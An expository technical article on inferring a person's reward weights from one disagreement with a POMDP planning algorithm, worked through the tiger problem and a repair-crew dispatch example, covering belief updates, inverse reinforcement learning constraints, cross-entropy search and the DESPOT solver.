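# Inferring a User's Reward Weights from Disagreements with a Planning Algorithm under Partial Observability

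## The setting: a planner, a user who disagrees, and a hidden state

A planning algorithm chooses actions by predicting their consequences and scoring those consequences against a set of goals. Organisations use such programs to allocate scarce resources, for instance to assign repair crews to broken machines. Often a person has to approve the program's recommendation, and sometimes that person would have chosen differently. If the person and the program work from the same list of goals, their disagreement is evidence about how much the person values each goal. Estimating this is a task for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. The task is harder when nobody can see the true state of the world, because a person and a program with identical goals may still choose different actions if their beliefs about that state differ.

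A dispatcher for a heating and air conditioning repair firm might have two free repairers and three sites that all seem to have faults. The software recommends sending both repairers to site 1. The dispatcher would rather send one to site 1 and the other to site 2, and asks why two customers should wait while two people work on the same fault. *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search* (Kraske, Saksena and colleagues, 2023) simulated this kind of disagreement to estimate a user's priorities from one proposed action.

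The dispatcher could disagree for several reasons. Perhaps the software attaches a larger penalty to a long breakdown at site 1 than the dispatcher would. Perhaps the dispatcher is more confident that one repairer can fix the fault, or has just learned something from the customer at site 2 that never reached the software. Or perhaps the dispatcher has not looked far enough ahead to see what the second repairer adds. Only the difference in penalties concerns goals and their importance, but basic inverse reinforcement learning attributes the whole disagreement to that difference. It therefore helps to define the model precisely before drawing conclusions from it.

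The planner is the algorithm that recommends actions, and the user is the person who sees the recommendation and may propose a different action. An action discrepancy occurs when the user's proposed action differs from the planner's at the same point in the task.

### States, beliefs and rewards

The standard model of sequential choice with a hidden state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, describe its parts, which in the notation used here are:

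- S, the set of states the world can be in, and A, the set of available actions;
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- Ω, the set of possible observations, and O(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′;
- R(s, a), the reward for taking action a in state s;
- γ, a discount between 0 and 1, by which a reward shrinks for every step of delay.

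"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.

An agent in a POMDP receives observations but never sees the state itself, so it has to choose actions based on everything it has done and observed so far. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, but the agent can keep a belief instead. A belief is a probability distribution b over the states, where b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that once the agent has the correct belief, no further detail about past actions or observations would improve its knowledge of the present state. Storing only the most probable state would discard the agent's uncertainty, so it couldn't tell when it was lost and should, like a lost traveller, ask for directions.

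After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over s gives the probability of each possible state after the action. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by P(o | b, a), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one.

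A four-cell corridor, also from Kaelbling and colleagues, illustrates the rule. Cell 3 is the goal, and the other three cells look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way; a move into an end wall leaves the agent where it is. Suppose the agent gives probability 1/3 to each of cells 1, 2 and 4, moves east, and does not see the goal. The prediction step gives 0.067 to cell 1, 0.3 to cell 2, 0.333 to cell 3 and 0.3 to cell 4. Not seeing the goal rules out cell 3, and dividing the rest by 0.667 leaves 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for cells 1, 2 and 4. After the agent moves east again and still does not see the goal, these become 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure it is in cell 4, although every cell it has seen looked the same.

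Rewards enter the model as a weighted sum. Let f(s, a) be a list of reward features, the measurable outcomes that count in the task, and let w be a list of reward weights, one number per feature, that set how much each counts. Then

R(s, a) = w · f(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + …

In the dispatch problem the features are the penalties for faults left too long at each site and the wages of each repairer. Two people can agree about all of these and still rank the same actions differently, because they multiply them by different weights. The planner ranks actions by their value, Q_w(b, a), which is the expected total reward of taking action a at belief b and following a stated plan afterwards. If that plan is the best one available under w, then

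Q_w(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) w · f(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V_w(b′)

where V_w(b′) is the value of the best plan from the updated belief b′. The planner recommends the action with the highest Q_w. In the first term beliefs and weights multiply each other, and much of the difficulty with hidden states starts there: halving the weight on an outcome reduces its contribution to the immediate reward by exactly as much as halving its probability does.

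### From behaviour back to rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning reverses planning by inferring reward weights from actions. Stuart Russell proposed the problem in 1998. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments* (Choi and Kim, 2011) reports his formulation, in which the researcher must determine the reward function an agent is optimising from a record of its behaviour in varied circumstances, a record of its sensory inputs, and a model of its environment.

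Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave methods for the simpler case in which the agent sees the state directly (a Markov decision process, or MDP). Their test for a candidate reward is that, in every state, the agent's action must be worth at least as much as any other. Many rewards pass this test, including a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all actions equally good. Ng and Russell therefore added rules of thumb for choosing among the candidates, such as preferring a reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This difficulty is still part of the textbook statement of the problem, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) uses the same zero reward as its example of why behaviour alone does not determine the reward.

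Most of the work that followed Russell left out the senses he had mentioned. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that most approaches still modelled the observed agent with an MDP. Choi and Kim had included the senses ten years earlier. In their version, the learner (the program that does the inferring) is given every part of a POMDP except R, together with an expert's behaviour, and looks for an R that makes the behaviour optimal. This takes more computation because the expert's policy, a complete rule for choosing actions, has to be compared with infinitely many others. A finite MDP has a finite number of policies, but a POMDP policy has to name an action for every possible belief.

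Choi and Kim want the expert's reward function, although copying the expert would be simpler. Unlike a policy, which fits the problem it came from, a reward function can generate sensible actions in a different problem of similar structure. Economists have the same motive. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare IRL with a branch of econometrics that estimates people's preferences from sequences of choices and then predicts how they would respond to changes no one has yet made. Their example is a study that estimated Danish car owners' preferences under high taxes on new cars and used them to calculate the effect of lower taxes. The largest published application of IRL that Rawat and Rust know of estimated route preferences from 110 million trips on Google Maps.

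An action discrepancy may supply only one choice, but it provides information that ordinary IRL lacks. The planner's weights are known, so the learner can start from them and estimate how the user's differ. The user has also seen a specific action and preferred another, so the learner can compare two actions at one belief instead of one policy with infinitely many. Kraske and colleagues define the task as estimating the user's weights given the POMDP, the belief, the planner's action and the user's proposed action.

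Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a closely related task in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An agent acts for a human in one task after another, and the human demonstrates the desired behaviour only when the agent's choice surprises them. The data are again disagreements, but they accumulate across tasks, and the agent aims to cause as few as possible.

### Three meanings of "partial observability"

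Researchers use the phrase for situations that call for quite different remedies.

The user and the planner may have the same information. Neither sees the state, and both have the same observations and hold the same belief, as when the dispatcher and the software read the same unreliable fault reports. This is also true in Choi and Kim when the learner works from a record of the expert's actions and observations, since it can then reconstruct the expert's belief at every step. In this case, the hidden state makes Q_w harder to compute but doesn't cause the user and the planner to disagree.

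In other cases the user has private observations or a mistaken model of the world. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes a person who walks around an obstacle that a robot's sensors miss. The robot learns to make the same detour where there is no obstacle. If it were fitting reward weights, it would have to attribute the detour to a preference for longer routes. *Task-Guided Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Information* (Djeumou, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) narrows this kind of gap between what the person and the learner know by giving the learner a task specification as well as the demonstrations. Economists include the gap in the model from the start. In the approach Rawat and Rust describe, people always take their best action, but their choices look partly random because they respond to details the observer cannot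 see.

A mistaken model causes similar errors. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) found that standard IRL learned wrong rewards from users who misunderstood how their actions affected the world. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) also estimates an agent's assumptions, for agents that know the general structure of a task but not its parameters.

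Finally, the learner may see only part of what the user does. Osa and colleagues cite work by Bogert and Doshi in which a robot must find a route around other robots on patrol, and has to infer what those robots are optimising while obstacles partly block its view. An early version of the method skipped the stretches the robot could not see. A later one treated the missing stretches as unknowns and estimated them along with the reward. The patrolling robots may have full information about their own positions even though the learner's record of their behaviour is incomplete. A single action discrepancy avoids this problem because the user states the proposed action to the planner directly.

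### What the basic method assumes

The basic method requires the right features as well as a shared belief. Kraske and colleagues assume that the user understands the features and differs from the planner only in how to weigh them. Suppose the dispatcher is sparing a repairer who has just worked a double shift. If no feature records tiredness, the learner will still attribute the choice to site penalties and wages, because those are the only features it has.

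The method also assumes that the learner knows the correct dynamics, T and O. Djeumou and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of their own work. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) shows that it can be relaxed for one class of problems, in which an agent gathers observations until it decides to stop. The algorithms for these problems don't need to know the probabilities behind the agent's observations or solve a POMDP.

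Another assumption is that the user plans well, so that the action they propose is at least as good as the planner's under the user's own weights. This looks like the most doubtful assumption for a person working in their head, since POMDPs are hard even for computers. But some version of it is needed to infer preferences. Rawat and Rust use this requirement to distinguish inferring preferences from merely summarising behaviour, which doesn't assume rational choice but also doesn't reveal preferences.

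### The tiger problem

The calculations below use the tiger problem, with which Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate POMDP planning. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward, here a pile of gold. The agent can open the left door, open the right door, or listen. Finding the gold gives a reward of 10, meeting the tiger gives −100, and listening gives −1. Listening leaves the tiger where it is and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

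There are two states, tiger-left and tiger-right. Three features are enough: gold found, tiger met, and listened. Each equals 1 when the event happens and 0 otherwise. The planner's weights for these features are w = (10, −100, −1). Opening the left door gives f = (1, 0, 0) and a reward of 10 in tiger-right, and f = (0, 1, 0) and a reward of −100 in tiger-left.

The agent begins with a belief of 0.5 for each side. Opening a door at that point has an expected immediate reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45, against −1 for listening, so it listens. Suppose it hears the tiger on the left. Because listening does not move the tiger, the prediction step leaves both probabilities at 0.5, and the observation does the rest:

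b′(tiger-left) = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.425 / 0.5 = 0.85

A second sound from the left would raise this to about 0.97, while a sound from the right would cancel the earlier one and return the belief to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more sounds have come from one side than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best long-run plan for a discounted version of the problem is to listen until one side leads by two sounds, then open the other door. When they lowered the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65% and kept the same rewards and penalties, the necessary lead rose to five.

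After one sound from the left, the planner recommends listening again. A user hears the same sound and also assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, but proposes opening the right-hand door now.

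## What one disagreement reveals about the weights

If the user at the two doors chooses sensibly by their own weights, opening the right-hand door must be worth at least as much to them as listening again. This condition is a single linear inequality in the weights, provided what happens after the first action is known on both sides.

### From a choice to an inequality

Fix a plan for everything after the first action. The feature expectations μ(b, a) are then the expected discounted totals of each feature when the agent takes action a at belief b and follows that plan afterwards. Because reward is a weighted sum of features, and the weights stay the same throughout the task, the value of the action is a weighted sum too:

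Q_w(b, a) = w · μ(b, a)

The vector μ records how much of each outcome to expect, and w how much each outcome matters. Choi and Kim brought this decomposition from MDPs to POMDPs by averaging the features over the belief, f(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) f(s, a). The rest is a recursion over beliefs:

μ(b, a) = f(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) μ(b′, a′)

Here a′ is the action the plan prescribes at the updated belief b′. The calculation has the same form as the one for Q_w, except that it computes a list of totals instead of one number.

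Write μ_user for the feature expectations of the user's action and μ_planner for those of the planner's. The user's preference then means

w · (μ_user − μ_planner) ≥ 0

Kraske and colleagues use the same test in their repair problem, which requires the user's action to have a Q-value at least as high as the planner's. Each weight vector is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The points where the two actions tie form a flat boundary through the origin, a line for two features and a plane for three. The feasible weights are the points on one side of this boundary, a half-space. The planner's weights lie on the other side, because otherwise the planner would have chosen the user's action.

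A full demonstration supplies more of these inequalities than a correction, which supplies only one. In Brown and Niekum (2018), *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an expert's action must be better than every alternative in the same state, so one observed choice yields a half-space for each alternative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of feedback with five queries each, and demonstrations left the smaller region of feasible weights.

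### The tiger example

The arithmetic is easier to follow if the user's weights multiply the planner's rewards. Let w_L multiply the reward of −1 for listening, w_G the 10 for the gold and w_T the −100 for the tiger. For the planner, all three weights equal 1. Kraske and colleagues set up their repair problem in the same way.

For simplicity, suppose the task ends when the agent opens a door or walks away, walking away earns nothing, and there is no discounting. The planner's policy is to listen once more, open the right-hand door if the new sound also comes from the left, and otherwise walk away. At a belief of 0.85, the next sound comes from the left with probability 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. Overall, the agent finds gold with probability 0.7225, finds the tiger with probability 0.0225, and walks away with probability 0.255.

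| Plan at belief 0.85 | Listens | Gold | Tiger | Value to the planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: open now | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | −6.5 |
| Planner: listen once more, then open or walk away | 1 | 0.7225 | 0.0225 | 3.975 |

Subtracting the planner's row from the user's and multiplying by the rewards gives the constraint on the user's weights:

w_L + 1.275 w_G − 12.75 w_T ≥ 0

With all multipliers at 1 the left side is −10.475, the difference between the two values. Changing any one multiplier far enough brings it to zero:

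| Only change | Multiplier | Reward becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger penalty | w_T = 0.178 | −17.8 instead of −100 |
| Gold | w_G = 9.22 | 92.2 instead of 10 |
| Listening cost | w_L = 11.48 | −11.48 instead of −1 |

A user who hardly minds the tiger, one who badly wants the gold, and one who hates waiting could all make the same choice, so we can't tell from the choice alone which kind of user made it.

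It does fix a trade-off. The two plans end differently only when the second sound would have contradicted the first, which happens 25.5% of the time and leaves the tiger equally likely to be on either side. In those cases the user has opened the right-hand door, while the planner walks away. By opening now, the user saves one listen and accepts a 25.5% chance of what amounts to a coin toss between gold and tiger. If c, g and t are the sizes of the listening cost, the gold reward and the tiger penalty, the constraint becomes

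t − g ≤ 7.84 c

For this user, the penalty for meeting the tiger can exceed the reward for finding gold by at most 7.84 times the penalty for listening once. For the planner, the difference is 90 times the listening penalty. Each change in the table reduces that multiple to 7.84.

The constraint compares opening only with the planner's recommendation. If the user could also have walked away at once, a user who picked the best available action would open only if opening were worth at least zero, which requires 8.5 w_G ≥ 15 w_T. Raising the listening cost alone doesn't satisfy this condition, since opening is still worth −6.5, but either of the other two single changes does. An analyst who knows that the user considered every option can therefore rule out more weights than an analyst who knows only that the user disliked the recommendation.

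### Outcomes that drop out of the comparison

A feature affects the inequality only if the two plans produce different amounts of it. In *Leveraging Counterfactual Paths for Contrastive Explanations of POMDP Policies*, Kraske, Laouar and Sunberg (2024) calculated feature expectations for a robot that searches a grid for a missing person while visiting places of interest. They used these values to explain plans to a user, but they can also be used in the inequality.

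In the first case, finding the person is worth 500 and visiting one marked cell is worth 3. The optimal plan has feature expectations of 0.731 for the person and 0.036 for the cell. A path that a user might draw has 0.296 for the person and 0.684 for the cell. If the user prefers the drawn path, then 0.648 w_cell ≥ 0.435 w_person. If only one weight differs from the planner's, the cell must be worth at least 336 instead of 3, or the person less than 4.5 instead of 500. In the simulated run, the drawn path earned more than the optimal plan, 334 against 270, because it happened to lead to the person. A user who proposes the drawn path because they already know this isn't choosing based on the planner's belief, so the calculated weights would be wrong.

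The second case has three marked cells, worth 3, 1 and 1, and a person worth 100. The user asks why the robot skipped the most valuable cell and draws a path to it, but the battery would run out before the robot got there. Both the optimal plan and the shortened version of the user's path therefore have a feature expectation of zero for that cell, so its weight drops out of the inequality. The shortened path crosses one of the cells worth 1 more often than the optimal plan does. If the other weights stay at the planner's values, the inequality can hold only if the user values that cell at about 94 instead of 1. But the user drew the path to reach the most valuable cell and overlooked the battery limit.

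### Zero weights and the missing scale

A weight of zero on every feature satisfies any inequality of this form, like the all-zero reward in ordinary IRL. Multiplying a feasible weight vector by a positive number also leaves it feasible. More generally, a user's choices give information about the direction of their preference vector but not its length, as Sakaue (2026) points out in *Simple Projection-Free Algorithm for Contextual Recommendation with Logarithmic Regret and Robustness*.

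If the user puts positive weight on listening, we can remove this freedom without losing anything by setting w_L = 1 and measuring the other weights relative to it. The tiger constraint then becomes w_T ≤ 0.0784 + 0.1 w_G, which defines a region in the (w_G, w_T) plane. In these units, the person who hates waiting has w_G = w_T = 0.087, so multiplying the weight on listening by 11.48 describes the same preferences as dividing the other two weights by 11.48.

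The scale of the weights can be measured if part of the reward is already known. In the problem that Amin and colleagues study, a person maximises the sum of a private reward θ and a known reward R for the current task. The inequality becomes (θ + R) · (μ_user − μ_planner) ≥ 0. Its boundary in the space of θ generally misses the origin, so doubling θ can change the person's choice. If the agent can choose the tasks, it can vary R and find θ by a form of binary search.

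Numerical closeness is a poor guide to whether two sets of weights produce the same policy. Choi and Kim give an example from their discounted version of the tiger problem. Cutting the gold reward from 10 to 5.68 leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Changing the listening reward from −1 to 3.05 produces a different policy, worth 1.02 instead of 1.93 under the original rewards. Yet the second change is smaller when measured by straight-line distance over the whole reward table, at 5.73 against 6.10.

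### When the rest of the plan depends on the weights

The half-space came from fixing the plan after the first action, but a user with different weights might continue differently. If the second sound contradicts the first, the planner's fixed plan is to walk away and earn nothing. For the user with w_T = 0.178, listening once more and then opening a door would be worth about 4.8, so the fixed plan understates what listening is worth to that user.

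Letting the follow-up plan be the best one for each w gives

Q_w(b, a) = max over plans π of w · μ^π(b, a)

where μ^π(b, a) is the vector of feature expectations when π is the follow-up plan. Each plan contributes a linear function of w, and Q_w follows whichever is highest. Such a maximum is convex: its value at the average of two weight vectors is never above the average of its two values. With finitely many plans it is also piecewise linear. Roijers, Whiteson and Oliehoek, in *Point-Based Planning for Multi-Objective POMDPs*, illustrate this with plans that yield (1, 8), (5, 6) and (7, 2) on two objectives. If the first objective has weight v and the second 1 − v, the best plan is (1, 8) up to v = 1/3, then (5, 6) up to v = 2/3, then (7, 2). For MDPs, Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that optimal Q-values are convex in the reward.

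The user's preference now requires one convex function to be at least as large as another. The difference between two convex functions need not be convex or concave, so the feasible region may no longer be convex and may even consist of separate pieces.

In one small dispatch problem, the planner's action gives each of two sites a 0.6 chance of a repair. The user instead wants to send a repairer to a depot between them, from which the repairer can later fix either site for certain, but not both. The user's action is worth the larger of w₁ and w₂, and the planner's is worth 0.6 (w₁ + w₂). Someone who cares only about site 1, with weights (1, 0), prefers the depot by 1 to 0.6, and so does someone who cares only about site 2. Someone with the average of their weights, (0.5, 0.5), prefers the planner's action by 0.6 to 0.5. The feasible region is therefore two wedges that meet only at the origin,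 and averaging an estimate from each could produce weights that don't explain the user's choice.

In the tiger example the region stays convex because opening a door ends the task, so the user's side has only one plan. That plan must now beat every way of continuing after listening, and each continuation adds a half-space. One is to keep listening until one side leads by two sounds and then open the opposite door. Starting from belief 0.85, this patient plan takes 1.685 listens on average, finds gold with probability 0.970 and meets the tiger with probability 0.030. Opening now beats it only if

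1.685 w_L − 1.198 w_G − 11.98 w_T ≥ 0

or, in the sizes used earlier, g + t ≤ 14.06 c. The sign on gold has reversed. When conflicting sounds meant walking away, a larger gold reward was a reason to open now. The patient agent finds the gold more often than the user does, so a larger reward is a reason to keep listening.

The estimates change once the agent may listen as often as it likes and always acts optimally afterwards. No increase in the gold reward alone can then explain the user's choice, and the tiger multiplier has to fall to 0.041, less than a quarter of the earlier figure. Only the listening multiplier stays the same, at 11.48, because listening again is not worthwhile at that value.

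Knowing the user's whole policy avoids the problem, because the follow-up plan is then part of the data. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) use this fact for MDPs in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*. With the expert's policy fixed, all the constraints on the reward are linear, and standard software solved a 256-cell grid in 1.65 seconds. They note that most other formulations of IRL are non-convex, so solvers can only search for a local optimum. A user who names one action hasn't supplied a policy, so Kraske and colleagues run a POMDP solver to estimate both Q-values under the candidate weights.

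### A second disagreement

Another disagreement adds another inequality, and the user's weights must satisfy both. How much this narrows the possible weights depends on the belief at which the disagreement occurs. Repeating the same choice at belief 0.85 would give the same half-space. Similarly, Amin and colleagues point out that an agent that keeps meeting similar tasks learns little more about the reward, though it may already know how to behave in them.

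Suppose instead that the user meets a new pair of doors and has heard nothing, so the belief is 0.5. The planner recommends listening. For simplicity, give it a fixed plan again: listen twice, open a door if the sounds agree, and otherwise walk away. Its feature expectations are 2 listens, 0.7225 gold and 0.0225 tiger. The user would rather walk away immediately, which has feature expectations of zero. The new constraint is

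2 w_L − 7.225 w_G + 2.25 w_T ≥ 0

Together with the constraint from belief 0.85, this rules out two of the three explanations. A change in the tiger penalty alone would need w_T to be at least 2.32, but the choice at 0.85 required at most 0.178. A change in the gold alone would need w_G to be both at most 0.59 and at least 9.22. A listening multiplier of 11.48 satisfies both constraints, so only the explanation that the user hates waiting remains.

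That still doesn't determine the weights. The remaining region is a wedge between two planes that includes mixtures such as w_L = 5.1, w_G = 1 and w_T = 0.5. Unlike changing the listening weight alone, this mixture also makes opening at 0.85 better than walking away.

Some pairs of choices are incompatible. Suppose the same user, at a belief of 0.97, refuses to open the door and asks for another sound, planning to walk away if it comes from the other side. This requires 2.57 w_T ≥ w_L + 1.45 w_G. The only non-negative weights that satisfy both this and the constraint from the choice at 0.85 are all zero. Someone who takes a 15% risk of the tiger to avoid one listen, but listens again to reduce a 3% risk, isn't applying one fixed set of weights to these beliefs and plans, so at least one assumption of the model must be wrong.

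The volume of the feasible region is one measure of progress. Brown and Niekum describe an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes that draws random weight vectors and counts the share that fit. If the tiger multipliers are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the first disagreement leaves 8.9% of them. But if the reward sizes c, g and t are drawn uniformly between 0 and a common maximum, the same disagreement leaves 97.9%. The percentage depends so heavily on the units that it means little without a justification for the range of weights considered plausible beforehand.

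A planner has stronger guarantees if it recommends actions using its current estimate of the user's weights. Amin and colleagues enclose the feasible region in an ellipsoid and plan with the weights at its centre. Whenever the user objects, the new boundary passes through that centre, and the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining region is at least 12% smaller for three features. With d features, the number of recommendations that fall short by more than ε grows no faster than d² log(d/ε). A planner that always uses its own fixed weights has no such guarantee, because later boundaries may not cut the remaining region.

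This kind of learning can work even if the user doesn't name the best possible action. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) includes a version in which the learner sees only some action better than its recommendation, much as in an action discrepancy. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm for weight and feature vectors of length at most 1. Its total shortfall, measured by the user's own weights, stays below 13√d over any number of rounds, and no algorithm can improve on the growth with √d. The proof of the 13√d bound requires only that the user's choice be at least as good as the recommendation. The total counts losses only on choices that came up, so the estimated weights can remain wrong wherever no choice has depended on them.

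## Choosing the weights closest to the planner's

One disagreement narrows the user's weights only to a half-space, or to a more irregular region if the follow-up plan can change. Kraske and colleagues need a single set of weights to explain the disagreement to a dispatcher in one sentence, so they choose the feasible weights closest to the planner's. This suits their aim of telling the user only what is needed to clear up the misunderstanding.

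If w_planner stands for the planner's weights, their estimate is the w that solves

minimise ‖w − w_planner‖₁
subject to Q_w(b, a_user) ≥ Q_w(b, a_planner) and w ≥ 0

The L1 distance ‖w − w_planner‖₁ adds up the sizes of the changes to the individual weights, so raising one weight by 0.2 and lowering another by 0.3 gives a distance of 0.5. The first constraint is the user's preference from the previous section, where the follow-up plan can change as w changes. The second keeps every weight at zero or above, because the weights here multiply the planner's rewards and a negative weight would turn a penalty into a bonus.

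Choosing the closest weights also helps the method avoid setting every weight to zero, which would satisfy every such inequality. In the tiger problem, the all-zero weights are at a distance of 3 from the planner's, and much closer weights also satisfy the inequalities. But if the user's action does worse on every outcome that differs between the two actions, no positive weights on those outcomes can justify it. The method then sets all of those weights to zero, although a mistake by the user would be a more natural explanation.

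### Turning the constraint into a penalty

Kraske and colleagues replace the first constraint with a penalty, which leaves a single quantity U to minimise. Their printed formula, in the notation used here, is

U(w) = ‖w − w_planner‖₁ − λ max(|Q_w(b, a_planner) − Q_w(b, a_user)|, 0)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. This can't be what they intended. An absolute value is never negative, so taking the maximum with zero changes nothing, and the formula treats weights that satisfy the constraint in the same way as weights that violate it. The minus sign then makes U smaller as the gap between the two actions grows. In the tiger problem with the planner's fixed plan, U has its minimum at the planner's own weights if λ is below 1/12.75, or about 0.078. For any larger λ, U falls without limit as the weight on the tiger rises, which makes the user's choice harder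 and harder to explain.

The standard penalty for a constraint of the form G(x) ≤ 0, as given by Kroese in *Cross-Entropy Method*, is a positive number times max(G(x), 0). It is zero while the constraint holds and grows in proportion to any violation. The corresponding formula here is

U(w) = ‖w − w_planner‖₁ + λ max(Q_w(b, a_planner) − Q_w(b, a_user), 0)

With this version and λ above 0.078, the minimum in the tiger problem is exactly at w_T = 0.178, with the other weights unchanged. With a smaller λ, violating the constraint adds less to the objective than moving the weights does, so the estimate stays at the planner's weights. Kraske and colleagues report an estimate on the boundary where the two actions tie, so their program presumably used the standard penalty or an equivalent.

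### Searching with the cross-entropy method

If the follow-up plans are fixed, the closest feasible weights follow from simple arithmetic. If the plans can change with the weights, Q_w has no convenient formula, and the available estimates of it come from simulation. Kraske and colleagues therefore use the cross-entropy method, a random search that needs only the value of U at each point it tries. Kroese, Porotsky and Rubinstein, in *The Cross-Entropy Method for Continuous Multi-extremal Optimization*, give these steps for continuous problems:

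1. Choose a starting mean and a large standard deviation for each weight.
2. Draw a batch of candidate weight vectors from normal distributions with those means and standard deviations.
3. Calculate U for every candidate and keep the few with the lowest values, the "elite" samples.
4. Move each mean and standard deviation towards those of the elite samples.
5. Repeat from step 2 until all the standard deviations are very small, then report the means.

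Discarding any candidate with a negative weight enforces the second constraint. The cross-entropy method is named after step 4, which picks the normal distribution closest to the elite samples in cross-entropy, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

Kroese and colleagues illustrate the search on a curve with a lower peak near −2 and a higher one near 2. Starting from a mean of −6 and a standard deviation of 100, with 100 candidates per round and 10 elite samples, the search settled on the higher peak. The search can also stop too early. On the ten-dimensional Rosenbrock function, a standard test for optimisers, the basic version got stuck near 7.5, although the minimum is 0, and repeated runs stopped at other wrong values. Kroese and colleagues recommend shrinking the standard deviations more slowly in such cases.

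Kroese also notes that when several solutions are equally good, the search tends to fluctuate between them before settling on one. This affects disagreements whose feasible region has separate pieces, such as the earlier choice between attempting repairs at two sites and waiting at a depot between them. If the planner gives both sites a weight of 1, lowering either weight to 0.667 is enough to explain the user's preference for the depot. Both answers are equally far from the planner's weights, so the site reported to the dispatcher depends on chance.

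### Estimating the action values with DESPOT

Every candidate needs two action values, one for the user's action and one for the planner's. Kroese and colleagues drew 100 candidates per dimension in their experiments, so five weights would require 500 pairs of values in every round. Kraske and colleagues get the values from DESPOT, an online POMDP solver (one that plans only from the current belief).

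The direct way to look ahead is to build a belief tree with the current belief at its root. Each possible action is a branch, and each observation that could follow is a further branch leading to an updated belief. In the repair problem, the two repairers can go out in 16 ways and the three sites can produce at least 64 combinations of fault reports, so a tree three steps deep ends in more than a billion beliefs.

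Ye, Somani and colleagues (2016), in *DESPOT*, make the tree smaller by sampling:

1. Draw K scenarios. Each one has a starting state, drawn from the belief, and a list of random numbers for the steps ahead. Once the agent picks an action, the next random number determines what happens and what the agent observes.
2. Build a tree that includes every action but only the observations that occur in these scenarios. With 500 scenarios, the three-step tree shrinks to about two million tips.
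3. Estimate the value of a plan as its average discounted reward over the scenarios. To find the best plan, work backwards from the tips, averaging over observations and choosing the best action at each belief.
4. Subtract a small charge for every belief at which the plan specifies an action. Otherwise the solver may choose an elaborate plan that does well only because of accidents in the sampled scenarios.

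For large problems, even this tree is too big to build in full, so DESPOT keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value at each belief. It expands the most promising branches until the gap between the bounds at the root is small or time runs out. Ye and colleagues used it on problems with up to 10⁵⁶ states and found that 500 scenarios can be enough for some large problems.

### The repair example

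Kraske and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on one moment in a simulated repair problem with three sites, two repairers and 16 time steps. Each site has either no fault or a mechanical, electrical or coolant fault. At each step, a site without a fault stays that way with probability 0.7 and develops each kind of fault with probability 0.1. When a site has a fault, the report gives the right fault half the time, a wrong one 40% of the time and no fault 10% of the time. Repairer 1 specialises in coolant faults, and repairer 2 fixes any fault with probability 0.9 if the customer is at home. A fault left for three steps brings a penalty of 250 at site 1 or 125 at either of the other sites. Sending out repairer 1 costs 5 in wages, and sending out repairer 2 costs 4. The planner multiplies each of the three penalties and two wages by its own weight, and sets all five weights to 1.

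The dispatcher's disagreement with the software arises at step 5, when all three sites have faults. The planner's action is (1, 1), with both repairers at site 1, and the user's is (2, 1), with repairer 1 at site 2 instead. The estimated weights are

[0.680, 1.007, 1.000, 0.999, 1.000]

Only the penalty at site 1 has changed noticeably. Kraske and colleagues compare the user's valuation with the algorithm's in a sentence to the user that begins "You seem to value the penalty at Location 1 at 70%".

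The researchers proposed the alternative action themselves rather than getting it from a dispatcher, so there were no true weights to check the 0.680 against. A simulated user with known weights would have allowed such a check. Kraske and colleagues also say that existing IRL methods for POMDPs could in principle do the same job, but they had not yet compared those methods with their own. They present the example as a proof of concept, and it shows that the parts work together but not that the estimate is accurate.

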